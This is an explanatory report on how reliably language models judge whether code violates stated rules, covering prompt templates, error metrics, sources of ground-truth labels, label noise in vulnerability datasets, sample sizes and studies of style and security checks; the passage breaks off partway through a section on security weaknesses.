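# How reliably language models judge whether code breaks a stated rule, and how the prompt changes the verdict

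## What does it mean to ask a model whether code breaks a rule?

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text in response. It can take a rule in plain words and a piece of code, and return a verdict on whether the code breaks the rule. A model in this role is a judge, and code that breaks the rule is a violation. Software teams use these verdicts when reviewing changes to a program. Researchers use them to grade coding agents (models that write and edit software on their own) and to train new models.

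Take a short Java function that tests whether a number is a perfect square, and a common rule about names. The whole input to the judge may look like this:

```
Below are a rule and a piece of Java code.

RULE
Write method names in lowerCamelCase: the first word starts with
a lower-case letter, and every later word starts with a capital.

CODE
static boolean checkperfectsquare(int n) {
    int root = (int) Math.sqrt(n);
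    return root * root == n;
}

Does the code break the rule? Reply with one word, YES or NO.
```

The correct verdict is YES, because the name holds three words and should be `checkPerfectSquare`. Everything in the box except the rule and the function is the prompt template, the fixed text and layout into which a program inserts each new rule and piece of code. A one-word reply is called a direct answer. Some templates have the model write out its reasoning before the verdict, which is called chain-of-thought. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), Jin and Chen used a bare template much like this one, with a description of what the program should do in place of the rule. They compared it with a template that also asked for an explanation and one that asked for both an explanation and a corrected program. A judge can also check several rules at once. In *Cross-Cutting Security Analysis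 of LLM-Generated Code via Metamorphic Testing* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 received each snippet with nine rules and returned a verdict and one sentence of evidence for each rule.

### What a linter can check

For almost fifty years, programmers have had linters, which are programs that check code against fixed rules and give the same result every time. Checkstyle, a popular linter for Java, tests names against patterns of characters. One of its patterns accepts a lower-case letter, then a second lower-case letter or a digit, then any run of letters and digits. The name `checkperfectsquare` fits this pattern, although it should be written `checkPerfectSquare`. To find the missing capitals, a program would have to recognise "check", "perfect" and "square" as English words, which the pattern doesn't do.

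The name comes from Java solutions to programming contests, which Dodor and Lopes (2025) used in *Checkstyle+* to measure this gap. Checkstyle also accepted the class name `Codechef`, because the first letter is a capital, and `SimPle`, which is one word with a capital in the middle. Dodor and Lopes built a hybrid that gave nine rules on naming and documentation to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and left the rest to Checkstyle. In 380 files with 1,436 violations of the nine rules, Checkstyle alone found 1,052 and the hybrid found 1,434. Checkstyle raised two false alarms, meaning compliant code reported as a violation, and the hybrid raised one. The hybrid's near-perfect result deserves some caution, since the same model had found only 81% to 88% of the violations in ten trial files. The hybrid also took 47 seconds and cost about four cents per file, while Checkstyle took less than a second and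 cost nothing.

Google's experience suggests that traditional analysis can't check many of the rules used in ordinary professional work. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (Vijayvergiya, Lamblin and colleagues, 2024) describes AutoCommenter, a model that comments on departures from the company's coding guides. Three of the researchers, each with over ten years of experience building such tools, reviewed the 50 practices that the system flagged most often and judged 33 to be beyond traditional analysis. They initially disagreed on about 15% of the cases, so it is not always clear what traditional analysis can check.

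Some rules have no linter only because nobody has written one, and language models can now write it. Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, had Claude Opus 5 turn the contributor guides of 12 open-source projects into 823 small checking programs, averaging 43 lines each. Two software engineers examined 150 of these programs and accepted 87%. Where a program can check a rule, it is usually a better choice than a model judge, because it takes almost no compute to run and always gives the same result for the same code. A model judge is therefore mainly useful for the rules that such programs can't check.

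Before models could be given a rule in words, they could learn to detect violations from marked examples. Ochodek, Hebig and colleagues (2020) tested this approach with two makers of embedded software in *Recognizing lines of code violating company-specific coding guidelines using machine learning*. Engineers marked lines that broke a company rule. A tool called CCFlex counted the words and symbols in each line and used the counts to build a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no tests that separates violations from other lines. It did not use the text of the rule. At the second company, about 700 marked lines or fewer per rule were enough to find at least 97% of the violations, but for the worst rule only about one in five flagged lines was a real violation.

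A model that learns a rule from examples goes out of date when the rule changes, whereas a judge given the rule in its prompt can be updated by editing one sentence. CCFlex, trained on one company's old code, raised false alarms on the company's newer code because the house style for constants had changed. AutoCommenter had learned from some 800,000 past review comments, and when Google changed its advice on Python imports in 2022, the system kept enforcing the old advice until engineers blocked those comments.

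### Three kinds of rule

Ochodek and colleagues sorted their partners' 111 guidelines by the information a checker needs to spot a violation. A simplified version of their scheme for a judge has three kinds of rule.

Some rules are visible in the text of the code, and a linter handles these well. For example, a line must not exceed 120 characters, or the keyword `union` must not appear. In the web framework Django, contributors should use `assertIs` when a test checks for true or false. Dang and colleagues show an agent's patch that passed every test but broke this rule by using `assertTrue`.

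Other rules need interpretation. Whether a name describes its variable, or a comment explains a function's purpose, depends on how a reader understands the words. Competent readers can disagree even about rules that look mechanical. The engineers whom Ochodek and colleagues consulted disagreed about whether, under a camel-case rule, a function about an ECU (an electronic control unit) should be named `isECUPresent` or `isEcuPresent`. The researchers chose the second. Every accuracy figure for that rule depends on their choice, because it determined the ground truth, the labels treated as correct when scoring a judge.

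A third group of rules depends on facts outside the fragment. A guideline may require that a developer consult a handbook, or a design decision may concern cost or the way a company deploys its servers. Of the 1,759 obligations that Dang and colleagues drew from project documentation, 770 governed nothing that a checker could inspect in the finished work or in the record of how the agent produced it. A rule that depends on outside facts can still be easy to check when those facts are available. SymPy, a mathematics library, limits the first line of a commit message (the note that accompanies a change) to 71 characters. A program can easily count them, but a judge that receives only the changed function doesn't see the message.

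The same rule can therefore fall into a different category depending on how much code is shown. Anyone with the whole file can easily see that an import is unused. CCFlex classified code line by line, with at most a few neighbouring lines for context, and found about 3% of the unused imports in its test data.

### When the code does not settle the matter

A judge that can answer only YES or NO has to guess when the evidence is missing. Some designs allow another answer, either for when the rule does not apply or for when it applies but the fragment does not show whether the code obeys it. In *Cross-Cutting Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Code via Metamorphic Testing*, the judge could return "N/A" when the rule did not apply, for example when it was about databases and the code did not use one. The checking programs of Dang and colleagues use "not applicable" for the first case and "undetermined"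 for the second.

Models have difficulty recognizing when the code they are shown is not enough to decide whether a rule was broken. Su, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations*, asked four small open models whether software projects violated their own recorded design decisions, with "Code is Insufficient to Answer" as a third option. On 305 decisions that people had checked by hand, three of the models chose that option in only 64% to 69% of the cases that called for it. The fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, chose it in 92% of them, but 42% of its "insufficient" answers were wrong. All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages matter less than a flaw in the set-up that would also affect a stronger model. By default, the model saw only the five code snippets that a search had ranked closest to the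 decision, and its instructions said to count a decision with no trace in those snippets as a violation. If the relevant code ranked sixth, a project that followed the decision would be marked as violating it.

Another solution is to remove such rules beforehand. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, built a test of judges from rubrics, which are written yes-or-no criteria for a piece of work. They discarded about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or unverifiable, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" information with no date attached. This makes the labels clean, but the scores then measure only how judges perform on criteria already found to be decidable. A team that feeds in its whole rulebook may get worse results.

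### Counting the errors

A judge with two possible answers can err by flagging compliant code, which is a false alarm, or by passing code that breaks the rule, which is a missed violation. Most of the confusion about accuracy comes from combining these two errors into one number.

Suppose a judge examines 1,000 code fragments, 20 of which break the rule. The base rate, the share of examined code that actually breaks the rule, is 2%. The judge flags 18 of the 20 violations. It also flags one in ten of the 980 compliant fragments, which makes 98 false alarms. The table compares this judge with one that always answers "no violation".

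| Measure | Definition | The judge | Always "no violation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | share of real violations that it flags | 18 of 20 = 90% | 0% |
| False-alarm rate | share of compliant code that it flags | 98 of 980 = 10% | 0% |
| Precision | share of flagged code that really breaks the rule | 18 of 116 = 16% | undefined |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 26% | 0% |
| Accuracy | share of all verdicts that are correct | 900 of 1,000 = 90% | 98% |
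| Balanced accuracy | average of the accuracy on violations and on compliant code | 90% | 50% |

When violations are rare, a judge that never flags anything can score highest on plain accuracy. Its balanced accuracy is only 50%, the same as guessing. Plain accuracy has been misleading in real studies. On unused imports, CCFlex had an accuracy of 99.85%, but only 37 of the 45,302 lines were violations, so a tool that never flagged anything would have reached 99.92%.

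Developers notice precision most, because it is the share of warnings that are worth reading. Here five out of six warnings are wrong, although the judge is right about 90% of the violations and 90% of the compliant code. Precision is this low because few of the fragments break the rule. If half of them did, the same judge would have a precision of 90%. Test sets often contain about as many violations as compliant pieces, but everyday code seldom does, so precision on a test set is a poor guide to precision in use.

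More accurate judges reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) tested six recent models on whether short Python and Java programs met their written requirements. With corrected labels and a prompt that asked only for the verdict, the models wrongly rejected 3.7% of the correct programs and passed 1.0% of the buggy ones. If 10 programs in 100 are buggy, those rates imply a precision of about 75%. If only 2 in 100 are buggy, precision drops to about 35%.

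Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend balanced accuracy as the main measure for choosing a judge. Their reason lies in what happens when a judge estimates how often a model misbehaves:

measured rate = recall × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

With the judge in the table, a coding agent that breaks the rule 2% of the time appears to break it 11.6% of the time, and one that breaks it 4% of the time appears to break it 13.2% of the time. The judge's errors shrink the real gap of 2 percentage points to 1.6. That is a factor of 0.8, which equals the judge's recall minus its false-alarm rate. Balanced accuracy depends only on this difference and rises with it, and neither changes with the base rate.

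That is a good argument when comparing agents, but it does not apply to every use. In one case from Collot and colleagues, 83 of 1,000 items were violations. Judge A caught 63 of them with 133 false alarms, and Judge B caught 47 with 69. Accuracy and F1 favour B, but balanced accuracy favours A, 81% to 75%. Judge A raises four extra false alarms for each extra violation it catches. Balanced accuracy still favours it because, at this base rate, the metric gives a missed violation the weight of eleven false alarms. At the 2% base rate of the earlier example, the weight would be 49. A security team might accept such a weighting, but a team that enforces comment style surely would not.

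### Which class is "positive"

In statistics, the "positive" class is the one a test looks for, but studies of code judges disagree on which class that is. Jin and Chen treat correct code as positive, so their "false negative" is what this report calls a false alarm. Peng and colleagues likewise label work that satisfies the criterion as 1. Farrag avoids this ambiguity by using the terms "false rejection" and "false acceptance".

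The choice of positive class changes some of the numbers as well as their names. For the same 1,000 verdicts, the judge in the table has an F1 of 26% if violations are the positive class and 95% if compliant code is. Its balanced accuracy is 90% either way. From here on, violations are the positive class, and recall, precision and F1 refer to violations whatever convention the original study used.

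### What each error costs

In code review, false alarms are more dangerous to the tool than missed violations. Vijayvergiya and colleagues found that even a few bad experiences can erode developers' trust. They began by showing only comments with a model confidence of at least 0.98, although about 80% of the comments below that threshold turned out to be correct. A missed violation did less harm because a human reviewer still read the code and could catch it. The relative harm of the two errors changes when the model's verdict alone blocks or admits a change.

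When a judge grades coding agents, false alarms that fall evenly on every agent inflate all the violation rates but mostly preserve the agents' ranking. Uneven false alarms do more harm because they make an agent with an unusual but permissible style appear to break more rules than it does. Peng and colleagues point out that a verdict may also become part of a reward, the score that a model learns to raise during training. A false alarm then penalises good work, while a missed violation rewards the model for breaking the rule, which it has many chances to repeat during training.

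## Where do the correct answers come from?

Recall, precision and the false-alarm rate all compare a judge's verdicts with labels, and some labels are wrong. Any disagreement counts as the judge's error, even when the label is wrong. Each way of producing labels has its own characteristic kind of error, which affects how far a score can be trusted.

### Linter output

The easiest way to label code is to run a linter on it. This works for rules that the linter checks fully, but for other rules the labels omit the violations that the linter misses. Dodor and Lopes therefore used Checkstyle's warnings on their 380 Java files only as a starting point. A human reviewer removed the false alarms and added the violations that Checkstyle had missed, which made up 384 of the final 1,436. Without those additions, any of these that the hybrid tool reported would have counted as false alarms. The hybrid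 reported 1,435 violations and Checkstyle reported 1,054, so the hybrid's precision could not have exceeded 73% with Checkstyle's raw output as ground truth. Even the corrected labels depend on one person, and they omit any violation that both Checkstyle and the reviewer missed.

Labels from security scanners have a similar weakness. *LLMVul* (2026), a dataset of C and C++ functions written by language models, bases its labels on 54 text patterns and on Flawfinder, a scanner that flags calls to functions on a list of risky ones. For most of the functions labelled vulnerable, Flawfinder reported only that they called a dangerous function, with no more specific weakness. Such a call can be safe if the program checks its inputs first. Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023), in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, examined 70 samples from D2A, a dataset whose labels come from static-analysis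 warnings, and found that only 29% of the labels were accurate.

### Code broken on purpose

A researcher can also take correct code, edit it to break one rule, and keep both versions, labeling the original correct and the edited one a violation. If those labels are right, a judge that gives both versions the same verdict is wrong about one of them. However, the edit may not break the rule, and the original may already contain another violation.

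A bigger concern is that planted flaws differ from real ones. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security flaw datasets, reports that detectors found artificial flaws more easily than real ones, and that the ranking of detectors reversed between test suites. Planted violations can show whether a judge understands a rule, but its recall on them is probably higher than its recall on ordinary code.

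Using real code solves only part of this problem. Of the 41 datasets of code samples that Nong and colleagues examined closely, 20 took their flaws from real projects or public vulnerability reports. Only three kept each sample at the size at which people deploy the code. Most of the rest contain single functions, without the surrounding code that may make them safe or unsafe.

### Tests that pass or fail

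Running a program gives stronger evidence than reading it. If an input makes a function write outside its memory, the flaw is real. But tests show only behaviour, and many rules cover other things. The Django patch with the wrong assertion, described by Dang and colleagues, passed every test.

The software that runs the tests can also be wrong. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) started with 267 tasks from existing tests of AI agents and dropped 45 because their checking programs were defective. These included all 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. In 35 of the 37, the program that read the results counted skipped tests as passes. Five other tasks had answer keys that conflicted with the rules on default arguments, and three had faults in how the checker read or handled test reports.

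Yin and colleagues found such defects by building candidate solutions and labelling each one from the task's requirements before running any checker. They then investigated every disagreement between label and checker. They also reran each checker from the same starting state and altered its individual checks to see whether any verdict changed. If altering a check changes no verdict, the test cases do not exercise that check. The 222 tasks that passed this screening have 4,993 labelled solutions.

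Checkers written by a model can introduce a different error, which is rejecting valid solutions. Of 19 models tested in the same set-up, the best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, wrote checkers that rejected 95% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 67% of the valid ones. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, at least 88% of the wrong rejections came from checkers that rejected every solution to their task. Labels from such checkers would count much compliant code as violations, and a judge that correctly passed that code would seem to have poor recall.

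### Expert judgement

For rules that need interpretation, people usually assign the labels. In the most careful method, two experts or groups label every item without seeing each other's answers, and someone then resolves the disagreements, a step called adjudication. Peng and colleagues did this for 2,458 verdicts on the work of AI agents. The two groups agreed on 90.4% of the items. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.81. The labelling took about 500 hours, or 12 minutes per item.

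Adjudication corrects only the items on which the groups disagree, so errors that both groups make remain in the labels. The task is also hard for people, as the human annotators averaged only 90.5% balanced accuracy against the final labels on the items about coding agents.

It is quicker to show experts a model's answer and ask whether it is right. Su and colleagues did this for their 305 architectural decisions, with experts reading the models' answers and reasons before deciding on the label. A well-written explanation could persuade an expert to accept a wrong answer, which would raise the measured accuracy of the model that wrote it.

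*Understanding Developer-Analyzer Interactions in Code Reviews* (Cirisci, Luo and colleagues, 2024) shows how large this effect could be. Two experts separately sorted 100 conversations among Amazon developers about automated warnings into seven categories, such as "Tool is wrong", and agreed on 78. After they settled their differences, their labels matched those of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 on 57. Experts then read the model's reasons for the other 43, and in 31 cases at least two of three were willing to adopt its label. When Claude was shown the experts' labels, it changed its own in three cases.

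Agreement rose from 57% to 88%. Cirisci and colleagues concluded that language models can be more accurate than human experts at this task. That may be true, but the experiment had no independent ground truth, and the experts never read an equally fluent argument for a wrong label, so we can't tell whether the model corrected their mistakes or just persuaded them. It is safer to record the expert's verdict before showing them the model's answer.

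### Labels from repair commits

Researchers have measured label error most thoroughly in datasets of vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit. The rule here is that code must not contain one. Researchers build many of these datasets from commits (recorded changes to a project) that repaired a known vulnerability, and they label the earlier version of every function the commit changed as vulnerable. This produces many labels without anyone reading the code, but a repair often also changes functions that had no flaw, and these get the wrong label.

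Zhang and Chen (2026), in *VulValidate*, describe a fix to the compression library zstd that changed four functions. BigVul, a widely used dataset, labels all four vulnerable, but only one wrote past the end of a memory buffer. The commit just added logging statements to the other three.

*DiverseVul* (2023), which introduced another large dataset, describes three kinds of wrong label. The flaw may be spread over several functions, so no single one shows it. A function may have changed only to fit the repair, for example to pass a new parameter. Or the change may be unrelated to the flaw, such as altered spacing. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse and colleagues (2024) also found commits that were not security repairs.

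*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) introduced PrimeVul, a dataset with stricter labels. According to *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025), PrimeVul uses two labeling methods. One labels a function vulnerable only if the repair changed no other function. The other compares the changed functions with the public description of the flaw. The table gives the share of labels that each audit found correct.

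| Audit | BigVul | Devign | DiverseVul | PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DiverseVul*, 2023 | 25% | – | 60% | – |
| Croft and colleagues, 2023 | 54% | 80% | – | – |
| *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, 2024 | – | 24% | – | 86–92% |
| Risse and colleagues, 2024 | 39% | 47% | 65% | – |
| Zhang and Chen, 2026 | 40% | – | 56% | 92% |

The audits disagree partly because they define a correct label differently. Croft and colleagues accepted a label if the code was relevant to the reported flaw, while *DiverseVul* counted a label as wrong if a reader could not recognise the flaw from the function alone. Still, every audit of BigVul found at least 46% of the labels wrong or unconfirmed.

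Zhang and Chen's audit is by far the largest, covering all 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in three datasets. Claude Opus 5 rebuilt the old version of each program, wrote inputs meant to trigger the flaw, and ran them on the versions before and after the repair. The audit took about 20 minutes of agent time per function and cost $60,000. To reject a label, the agent had to find that no input triggered the flaw, show that the suspect code had run, and explain why it was safe. By this standard, 43% of BigVul's labels were wrong and another 16% were unresolved. In DiverseVul, 11% were wrong and 34% were unresolved.

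Two reviewers who did not see the agent's decisions supported at least 90% of them in every sampled group. The reviewers were Zhang and Chen themselves, which weakens the check a little. On BigVul, the agent agreed with Risse and colleagues' labels 77% of the time, about as often as two teams of human auditors agreed with each other.

Bad labels can raise scores as well as lower them. Zhang and Chen rescored five older detectors, all trained on the original labels, using corrected labels. On BigVul, all five lost between 4 and 27 points of F1. The precision of one, LineVul, fell from 91% to 47%. LineVul had probably learned, in part, to recognise functions that security repairs tend to change, and flagging those functions often counted as correct under the original test labels. The corrected test set also left out some functions, so the label changes may not explain the whole drop.

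Labels on supposedly safe code are even less certain, because they usually mean only that no fix has changed the function. *Beyond the Diff* (2026), which presents a dataset of 503,332 functions graded by confidence in their labels, warns that unchanged functions may contain unknown vulnerabilities. If a judge correctly flags one, its answer is counted as a false alarm. Zhang and Chen also found that about 10% of the distinct functions labelled vulnerable in their three datasets also appeared in those datasets with a safe label.

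### Whether developers acted on a warning

Companies often have no labels for their own code. In *Long-term Static Analysis Rule Quality Monitoring Using True Negatives*, Luo, Mukherjee and colleagues describe how Amazon monitors CodeGuru Reviewer, a conventional analysis tool that comments on changed code. They consider precision and recall infeasible to measure on industrial code because it has no ground truth. Measuring recall, for example, would require a list of the violations the tool missed.

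A common substitute is the fix rate, the share of warnings that lead to a change in the code. Amazon calculates it for each rule and code review. A review counts as fixed if the rule raised a warning on an earlier version of the change but raises none on the version that developers merge. If they fix only two of three warnings from the same rule, the review counts as not fixed.

The fix rate is higher for rules that are easy to obey. Developers usually remove a password written into the code, because that takes little work. They replace a weak encryption algorithm less often, since other systems may depend on it, although the warning may be just as correct. The fix rate also depends on when developers see a warning. Luo and colleagues cite Facebook's experience, where it rose from about 20% to over 70% when developers saw the same findings during code review instead of in a separate list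 afterwards, although the findings were no more accurate. Asking developers to rate warnings yields little data. Cirisci and colleagues cite studies in which developers rated fewer than 5% of them.

Luo and colleagues proposed counting true negatives, which they define as changed code that a rule covers but that raises no warning. For a rule about encryption, this would be a call to the encryption library with a secure algorithm. They chose five rules and followed each developer for up to 12 months after a first warning. One rule required developers to close file streams. Of the 246 developers warned under it, 142 fixed the problem in the same review. Only 62 later wrote code that the rule covered. In their next such review, 48 of them complied without a warning, four complied after a warning, and ten ignored the warning.

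After a few warnings, the fix rate settled at around 20% for all five rules, so it no longer distinguished good rules from bad ones. Developers who accepted a rule had stopped breaking it, so those who still received warnings were mostly the ones who disagreed with it. The rules did differ in true negatives, which are cases where compliant code correctly gets no warning. About half the developers went on to write compliant code under three of the rules, but only about 10% did under a rule on naming the expected owner of a storage location.

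This measures whether developers adopt a rule, but it can't replace labels. A violation that the tool misses counts as a true negative, so if the tool became less sensitive, developers would appear to be learning the rule. The method also needs a way to recognise code that a rule covers. For file streams, searching for a few function calls is enough. For a rule that comments must explain a function's purpose, almost any function would qualify. The samples were small, and Luo and colleagues do not present the results as statistically significant.

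The next table compares some of the test sets and their labels.

| Test set | Subject of the rules | Source of the labels | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodor and Lopes | Java naming and documentation | linter output, corrected by one reviewer | 1,436 violations in 380 files |
| Su and colleagues | architectural decisions | experts who had read the models' answers | 305 decisions |
| Peng and colleagues, coding part | instructions and project rules for coding agents | two independent groups, then adjudication | 843 verdicts |
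| Yin and colleagues | requirements of agents' tasks | constructed solutions, compared with test programs | 4,993 solutions |
| Zhang and Chen | security flaws in C and C++ | repair commits, then execution | 35,849 functions |

### How label errors change a score

Suppose a judge is right 95% of the time, the labels are right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. With two possible answers, judge and label agree when both are right or both are wrong:

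measured agreement = 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86

The judge appears to be 86% accurate. Against the same labels, a perfect judge would score 90% and a judge that is right 90% of the time would score 82%, so label noise also shrinks the differences between judges. If the label accuracy is known, the judge's true accuracy can be calculated from its score as (0.86 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80 = 0.95.

The correction fails when the errors are related, as they were for LineVul. Agreement rises to 95% if the judge is wrong only on items where the label is also wrong, and falls to 85% if the judge and the label are never wrong on the same item. A judge that resembles the source of the labels, such as a model scored against another model's verdicts, may therefore look better than a more accurate judge that makes different mistakes.

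A small label error matters more when violations are rare. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 fragments are real violations, and the judge has 90% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate. Suppose the labels mark all 20 as violations, but also 1% of the compliant code, about ten fragments. The labels are 99% accurate, yet a third of the fragments they mark as violations are compliant. The judge flags 18 of the 20 real violations and about one of the ten mislabeled fragments, so its measured recall is 19 out of 30, or 63%.

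### How many violations a test needs

Even with perfect labels, a small test gives an uncertain result. If a judge catches 90 of 100 violations, the standard error of its recall is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 100), or 3 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side, so the true recall probably lies between 84% and 96%. Adding compliant files to the test would not narrow this interval, because recall is measured only on violations.

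Comparing two judges takes many more. Suppose one has a recall of 90% and the other 93%. The usual standard allows a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (the significance level) and requires an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). If each judge sees a different set of violations, the number needed per set is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.93 × 0.07) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 1,350

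Where 2% of fragments break the rule, somebody would have to label about 67,500 fragments to find that many violations, and do it twice.

Comparing two judges takes far fewer items if both judge the same ones. A paired test, such as McNemar's, uses only the items on which one judge is right and the other wrong. If the better judge alone catches 5% of the violations and the weaker one alone catches 2%, about 610 violations in total are enough to detect the difference. *An Empirical Evaluation of Locally Deployed LLMs for Bug Detection in Python* (2026) used this test on 349 bugs. Llama 3.2 alone was right on 25 and Mistral alone on 29, while both were right or both wrong on the other 295. The test gave p = 0.68, which is no evidence of a difference.

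These figures depend on the items being independent, and often they aren't. A programmer who misnames one variable will probably misname the next, so the 1,436 violations in Dodor and Lopes's 380 files carry less information than the same number from separate projects. Zhang and Chen's dataset is similarly concentrated, with half of its functions from ten projects.

### What test sets leave out

A balanced test set is sensible for measuring recall, but it often has too few compliant examples to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. Suppose a judge with 90% recall raises three false alarms on 100 compliant fragments. Its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 8%. If 2% of fragments break the rule, its precision could then be anywhere from 65% down to 19%. *LLMVul* keeps the proportion of vulnerable functions that its labelling found, 7.2%, instead of balancing the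 set artificially. This makes recall harder to estimate, since 1,000 functions would contain only 72 violations.

A judge's false-alarm rate also depends on which compliant examples are used to test it. Repaired versions of faulty code are harder to tell from violations than randomly chosen functions are, so the same judge can have a much higher false-alarm rate on repaired code.

Zhang and Chen left out the functions they could not resolve, nearly a quarter of the total, much as Peng and colleagues removed ambiguous criteria. Leaving out such cases probably makes the test easier than real use. For vulnerabilities, strict filtering might leave almost nothing. Risse and colleagues thought that none of the truly vulnerable functions in their BigVul and DiverseVul samples could be recognised as vulnerable from the function alone. A judge that sees only the function may be guessing or relying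 on memory, even if its verdict matches the label.

### Test items in the training data

Memorization is a particular problem with public test sets, because a model may have read the code, its later repair and a description of the flaw during training. Its verdict is then weak evidence of how it would judge unfamiliar code. Nong and colleagues point out that developers of language models often don't disclose their training data, so outsiders can't assume that a model hasn't seen a test, or easily measure the effect if it has. Overlap between a dataset's own training and test parts is a simpler problem, but it was not addressed in 49 of the 90 datasets to which it applied.

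Memorisation is less of a risk when old code is given new labels. The programs that Dodor and Lopes used had been public for years, but the list of style violations was new, so Gemini could not have memorised it. This protection ends once the data is published. Yin and colleagues withheld their test cases from the models during the experiment but have since released the dataset, so future models may train on it. A team that tests a judge on its own private code and rules mostly avoids the problem if it also keeps the labels private. With public code, the team can compare the judge's scores on items from before and after the model's training cutoff. Lower scores on the newer items suggest memorisation, although those items may also be harder.

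## How accurate are models on a single piece of code, and which rules are hardest?

A model's accuracy can vary widely from one rule to another. Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, has an F1 of 89% on one of the design rules below and 11% on another, so an average over many rules is a poor guide to any single one. The studies in this section gave the model a snippet, a file or a few retrieved fragments, and their rules range from the spacing between symbols to the structure of whole systems.

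### Style rules

*A Study of Large Language Models in Detecting Python Code Violations* (Mohammed Salih and Sarhan, 2025) compared six models with two Python linters, Flake8 and Pylint. The study used 75 solutions to exercises from the programming site LeetCode, labelled for 27 types of violation, such as missing spaces, badly formed names and missing comments. Each model received the solutions in batches of 25 and, in a second test, received 15 of them one at a time.

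| Model or linter | Recall, batches of 25 | F1, batches of 25 | Recall, one by one | F1, one by one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69% | 81% | 73% | 85% |
| Flake8 | 66% | 79% | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 78% | 85% | 92% |
| Kimi | 39% | 56% | 42% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34% | 46% | 58% | 73% |
| Qwen 2.5-Max | 23% | 36% | 44% | 61% |
| Pylint | 21% | 35% | – | – |
| ChatGPT (4-Turbo) | 7% | 13% | 63% | 77% |

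Nearly all the errors were missed violations. In batches, four of the six models had a precision of at least 99%, and in the one-by-one test no model raised a false alarm.

Low recall here doesn't always mean that a model failed to recognise a violation. In the prompt that Mohammed Salih and Sarhan quote, the task is to find breaches of PEP 8, Python's official style guide, "or potential issues", and the 27 types aren't listed. PEP 8 doesn't require type hints (notes on what kind of data a function accepts) or early checks of a function's input, but a model that left these out lost recall, as did Flake8, which enforces little besides PEP 8. Claude's two-point lead over Flake8 therefore depends on which types were on the list. One type is also doubtful, because it counts class names that aren't in snake case (lower-case words joined by underscores) as violations, although PEP 8's convention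 for class names is capitalised words.

Every model scored higher when it received one solution at a time. The two tests used 75 and 15 solutions, so the gains of three or four points for Kimi and Claude may only reflect which solutions were in the smaller set. ChatGPT's recall rose from 7% to 63%, too large a jump to explain that way. With 25 solutions in one message, it probably reported a few problems and stopped.

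The models did better than the linters on rules about meaning. Claude flagged complex code without explanatory comments, functions nested inside other functions, and input that a function used without checking, and neither linter reported any of these. The linters did better when the same small fault occurred many times. A linter checks every comma, so it finds every missing space after one. In one solution, Gemini reported two of the eight spaces missing after commas and one of the three missing around operators.

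Recall was higher in the trials for the hybrid linter *Checkstyle+*, where the prompt spelled out the nine rules. Dodor and Lopes tried four models on ten Java files with 56 violations. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 of 89%, GPT-5 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 83% and OpenAI's o3 75%. All four had a precision of about 99%, so the differences came almost entirely from missed violations. In a separate trial, Dodor and Lopes raised Gemini's temperature, which controls how random the output is, from its minimum of 0 to 1, and recall rose from 67% to 88%.

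The hybrid's near-perfect recall in the main test is even more surprising because one would expect the best results on the ten sample files that Dodor and Lopes used to refine their prompt. The low number of false alarms is easier to explain. Gemini kept adding style advice that went beyond the nine rules, and no wording of the prompt fully stopped this. Dodor and Lopes therefore told it to mark such advice as a "warning" and only clear breaches as an "error", and they didn't count the warnings.

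The hybrid's lead over Checkstyle is also weaker evidence about linters in general than it appears. Catching some of the violations that Checkstyle missed, such as `checkperfectsquare`, does require knowledge of words. But Checkstyle also failed to flag a constant named `mod` that should be `MOD`, and Dodor and Lopes say a program could check that rule. They included a rule on documentation summaries because deciding whether a summary describes its method takes some understanding of language, but none of the sampled files broke that part of the rule. The only violations of the rule concerned punctuation and capital letters, and both tools found all of them.

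To see how many rules need a model, a team can start by checking which ones its linter has settings for. *Still Manual?* (2026) matched the 68 rules of Google's Java style guide to Checkstyle settings by hand and found no setting for 28% of them.

### Known security weaknesses

ISO/IEC 5055 is an international standard that measures software quality by counting serious weaknesses in the code, each identified by its number in a public catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Based Source Code Quality Assessment*, Pérez-Morera, Vílchez-Lizano and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash the specification of these weaknesses, an example of the expected output and one source file at a time. The 200 files, half in C# and half in PHP, came from two public collections of deliberately flawed programs. They removed comments and file names that gave the flaw away.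 An answer counted as correct only if it named the right weakness and quoted the faulty line.

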